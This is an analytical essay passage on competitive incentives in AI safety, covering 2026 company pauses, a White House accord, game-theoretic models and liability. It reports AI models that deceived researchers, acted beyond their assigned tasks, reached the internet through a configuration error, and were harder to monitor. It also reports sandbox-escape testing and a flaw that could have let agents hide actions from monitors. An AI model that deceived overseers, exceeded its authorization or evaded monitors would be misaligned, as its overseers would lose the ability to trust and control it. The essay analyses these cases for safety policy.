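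Another objection is that, even if making current systems useful also makes them safe, this may not hold for more capable ones. People can reward only the good behaviour they recognise. With a weak model, avoiding visible mistakes is nearly the same as being safe, but a stronger model might satisfy its users while doing damage they can't detect. OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra show how a model could make fewer visible mistakes without being safer. Astra violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor but was harder to monitor.

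Whether customers reward safety also depends on who would be harmed. A company will pay for an agent that won't delete the company's files, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to break into someone else's server to finish a job. Negative taxes are therefore most plausible for ordinary errors that hurt the user and least plausible for harm to outsiders.

### What companies did in 2026

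Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company matches its safeguards to the dangers of its models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February, dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The adoption game predicts this behavior for a company that expects its rivals to carry on. The change also resembles the experiment's finding that people took fewer risks when they were ahead.

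In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, it proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic made a unilateral commitment only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it. A company can accept evaluators even if its rivals don't, because they do little to reduce its lead. It could lose that lead by slowing down alone, so Amodei understandably wanted rivals to slow down too.

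OpenAI slowed its training unilaterally. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources towards safety, as Alex Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

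These pauses contradict the simplest version of the game, in which a developer never gives up an advantage alone. But OpenAI paused after incidents of its own, which probably raised its estimate of how much continuing would harm it. The pauses were also short, so it gave up little of its lead.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal tests. OpenAI said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers value both qualities, so commercial and safety reasons both favoured cancelling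 the model.

### Delaying a method and replacing it

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than two months after it scrapped the earlier version. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model outperformed GPT-6 Astra on one test of agents at less than a third of the cost. The article also reports that OpenAI rated the new model's cybersecurity risk "critical", and that this was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

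The cancellation delayed a more capable model by some weeks but did not lead OpenAI to replace its hazardous method with a safer one. The changes The Tribune lists are software patches, tighter network restrictions, and better monitoring and shutdown systems, all of which restrict what agents can do without changing the training method. OpenAI then resumed reinforcement learning.

The restrictions may still have made the hazardous method safer to use. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes and repaired the flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)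 reports that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes.

In Gan's model, a delay reduces risk only because safety research continues during it. Without that research, a slower company would just spend longer at each dangerous stage. At the model's normal rate of safety research, a one-year delay cuts all later hazard by about 64%, and an 11-day delay cuts it by about 3%. OpenAI may have learned faster than the model's normal rate, since it was concentrating on security.

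A delay could also lead developers to replace hazardous methods if a safer one became ready in the meantime. LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, so pauses of a few weeks are far too short for Scientist AI to catch up. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio says that LawZero lacks time and people, and that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. As a non-profit, LawZero has no market share to protect, so it can develop a method that companies would consider too slow. But companies would still have to adopt it, and they face the same incentives as before.

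### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It sets no penalties, and Gan notes that it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

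The companies have since agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as before. The audits could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. In the model, raising the share of computing spent on safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk from 75% to 54%, even after the companies speed up in response. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

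The accord could affect which method developers choose if auditors objected to particular kinds of training. But it doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings, so customers and rivals may never learn of them.

### Protection from the systems that remain hazardous

Some developers will probably keep using hazardous methods, so it matters whether safer systems could protect everyone else. Wide adoption of safer methods helps by leaving fewer hazardous systems. If 100 systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. If 95 switch to a method with negligible risk, that chance falls to about 5%. But if the remaining five are the most capable, their individual risks may be well above 1%.

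Safer systems could also defend people actively, by finding software flaws before attackers do or by helping to develop vaccines. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, while testing the company's sandboxes. The flaw could have let attackers run their own code on other people's computers, and Brotli's developers then released a fix. This shows that AI can help defenders, but these agents were of the hazardous kind, and nobody has shown that a more constrained system would have found the flaw.

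The same case shows that defence depends on more than capability. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A safer system that finds flaws more slowly might still protect people well if they installed fixes quickly, but it would do much less against an attack that exploits a flaw within minutes. In biology the delay can be longer still, because people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine after designing it.

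Safer systems used for defence therefore have to prevent or limit attacks from whatever hazardous systems exist at the time. They don't always have to be as capable as the hazardous ones, since defenders may have more computers and better access to the systems they protect.

### What rules and liability would change

In the 70–30 game, the hazardous method pays each developer 5 more than the safe one. A fine of more than 5 would therefore change the choice if regulators caught every violation, but it would have to exceed 10 if they caught half. A subsidy of more than 5 for the safer method would also change it. Subsidising computing in general is less reliable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that the effect of such subsidies on safety depends on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing.

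Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause to others. Suppose each developer that uses the hazardous method has to compensate its rival for the loss of 15. If only one developer uses it, that developer gets 70 − 15 − 15 = 40, less than the 50 it would get by staying safe. If its rival uses the hazardous method, a developer gets 30 by staying safe, because the rival covers the damage, and 20 by using the hazardous method too. Both developers therefore choose the safe method, although it performs no better than before.

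Liability works less well for catastrophes. If a system has a 1% chance of causing damage of 10,000, its developer should expect to pay 100. But a company worth only 200 can't pay more than that, so it expects to pay 2. Courts may also be unable to establish which system caused the harm. For the worst hazards, rules or compulsory insurance would have to apply before anything went wrong.

Governments may not introduce such rules soon. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Bengio doubts that enough regulation will arrive in time, even though the companies have asked for it. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn its steps into law, but that would make controls and audits compulsory without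 requiring a safer method.

The companies could agree on a rule among themselves, but this raises competition law problems, and each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule and the others respond as they like, risk falls by only 27% as much as it would if all three followed the rule.

Some constraints would also be easier to enforce than others. An auditor can check an agent's permissions by inspecting the system it runs on. To find out whether a company trained a model on individual steps or on final results, the auditor would need access to the training code and some assurance that the company had used that code to train the model it released.
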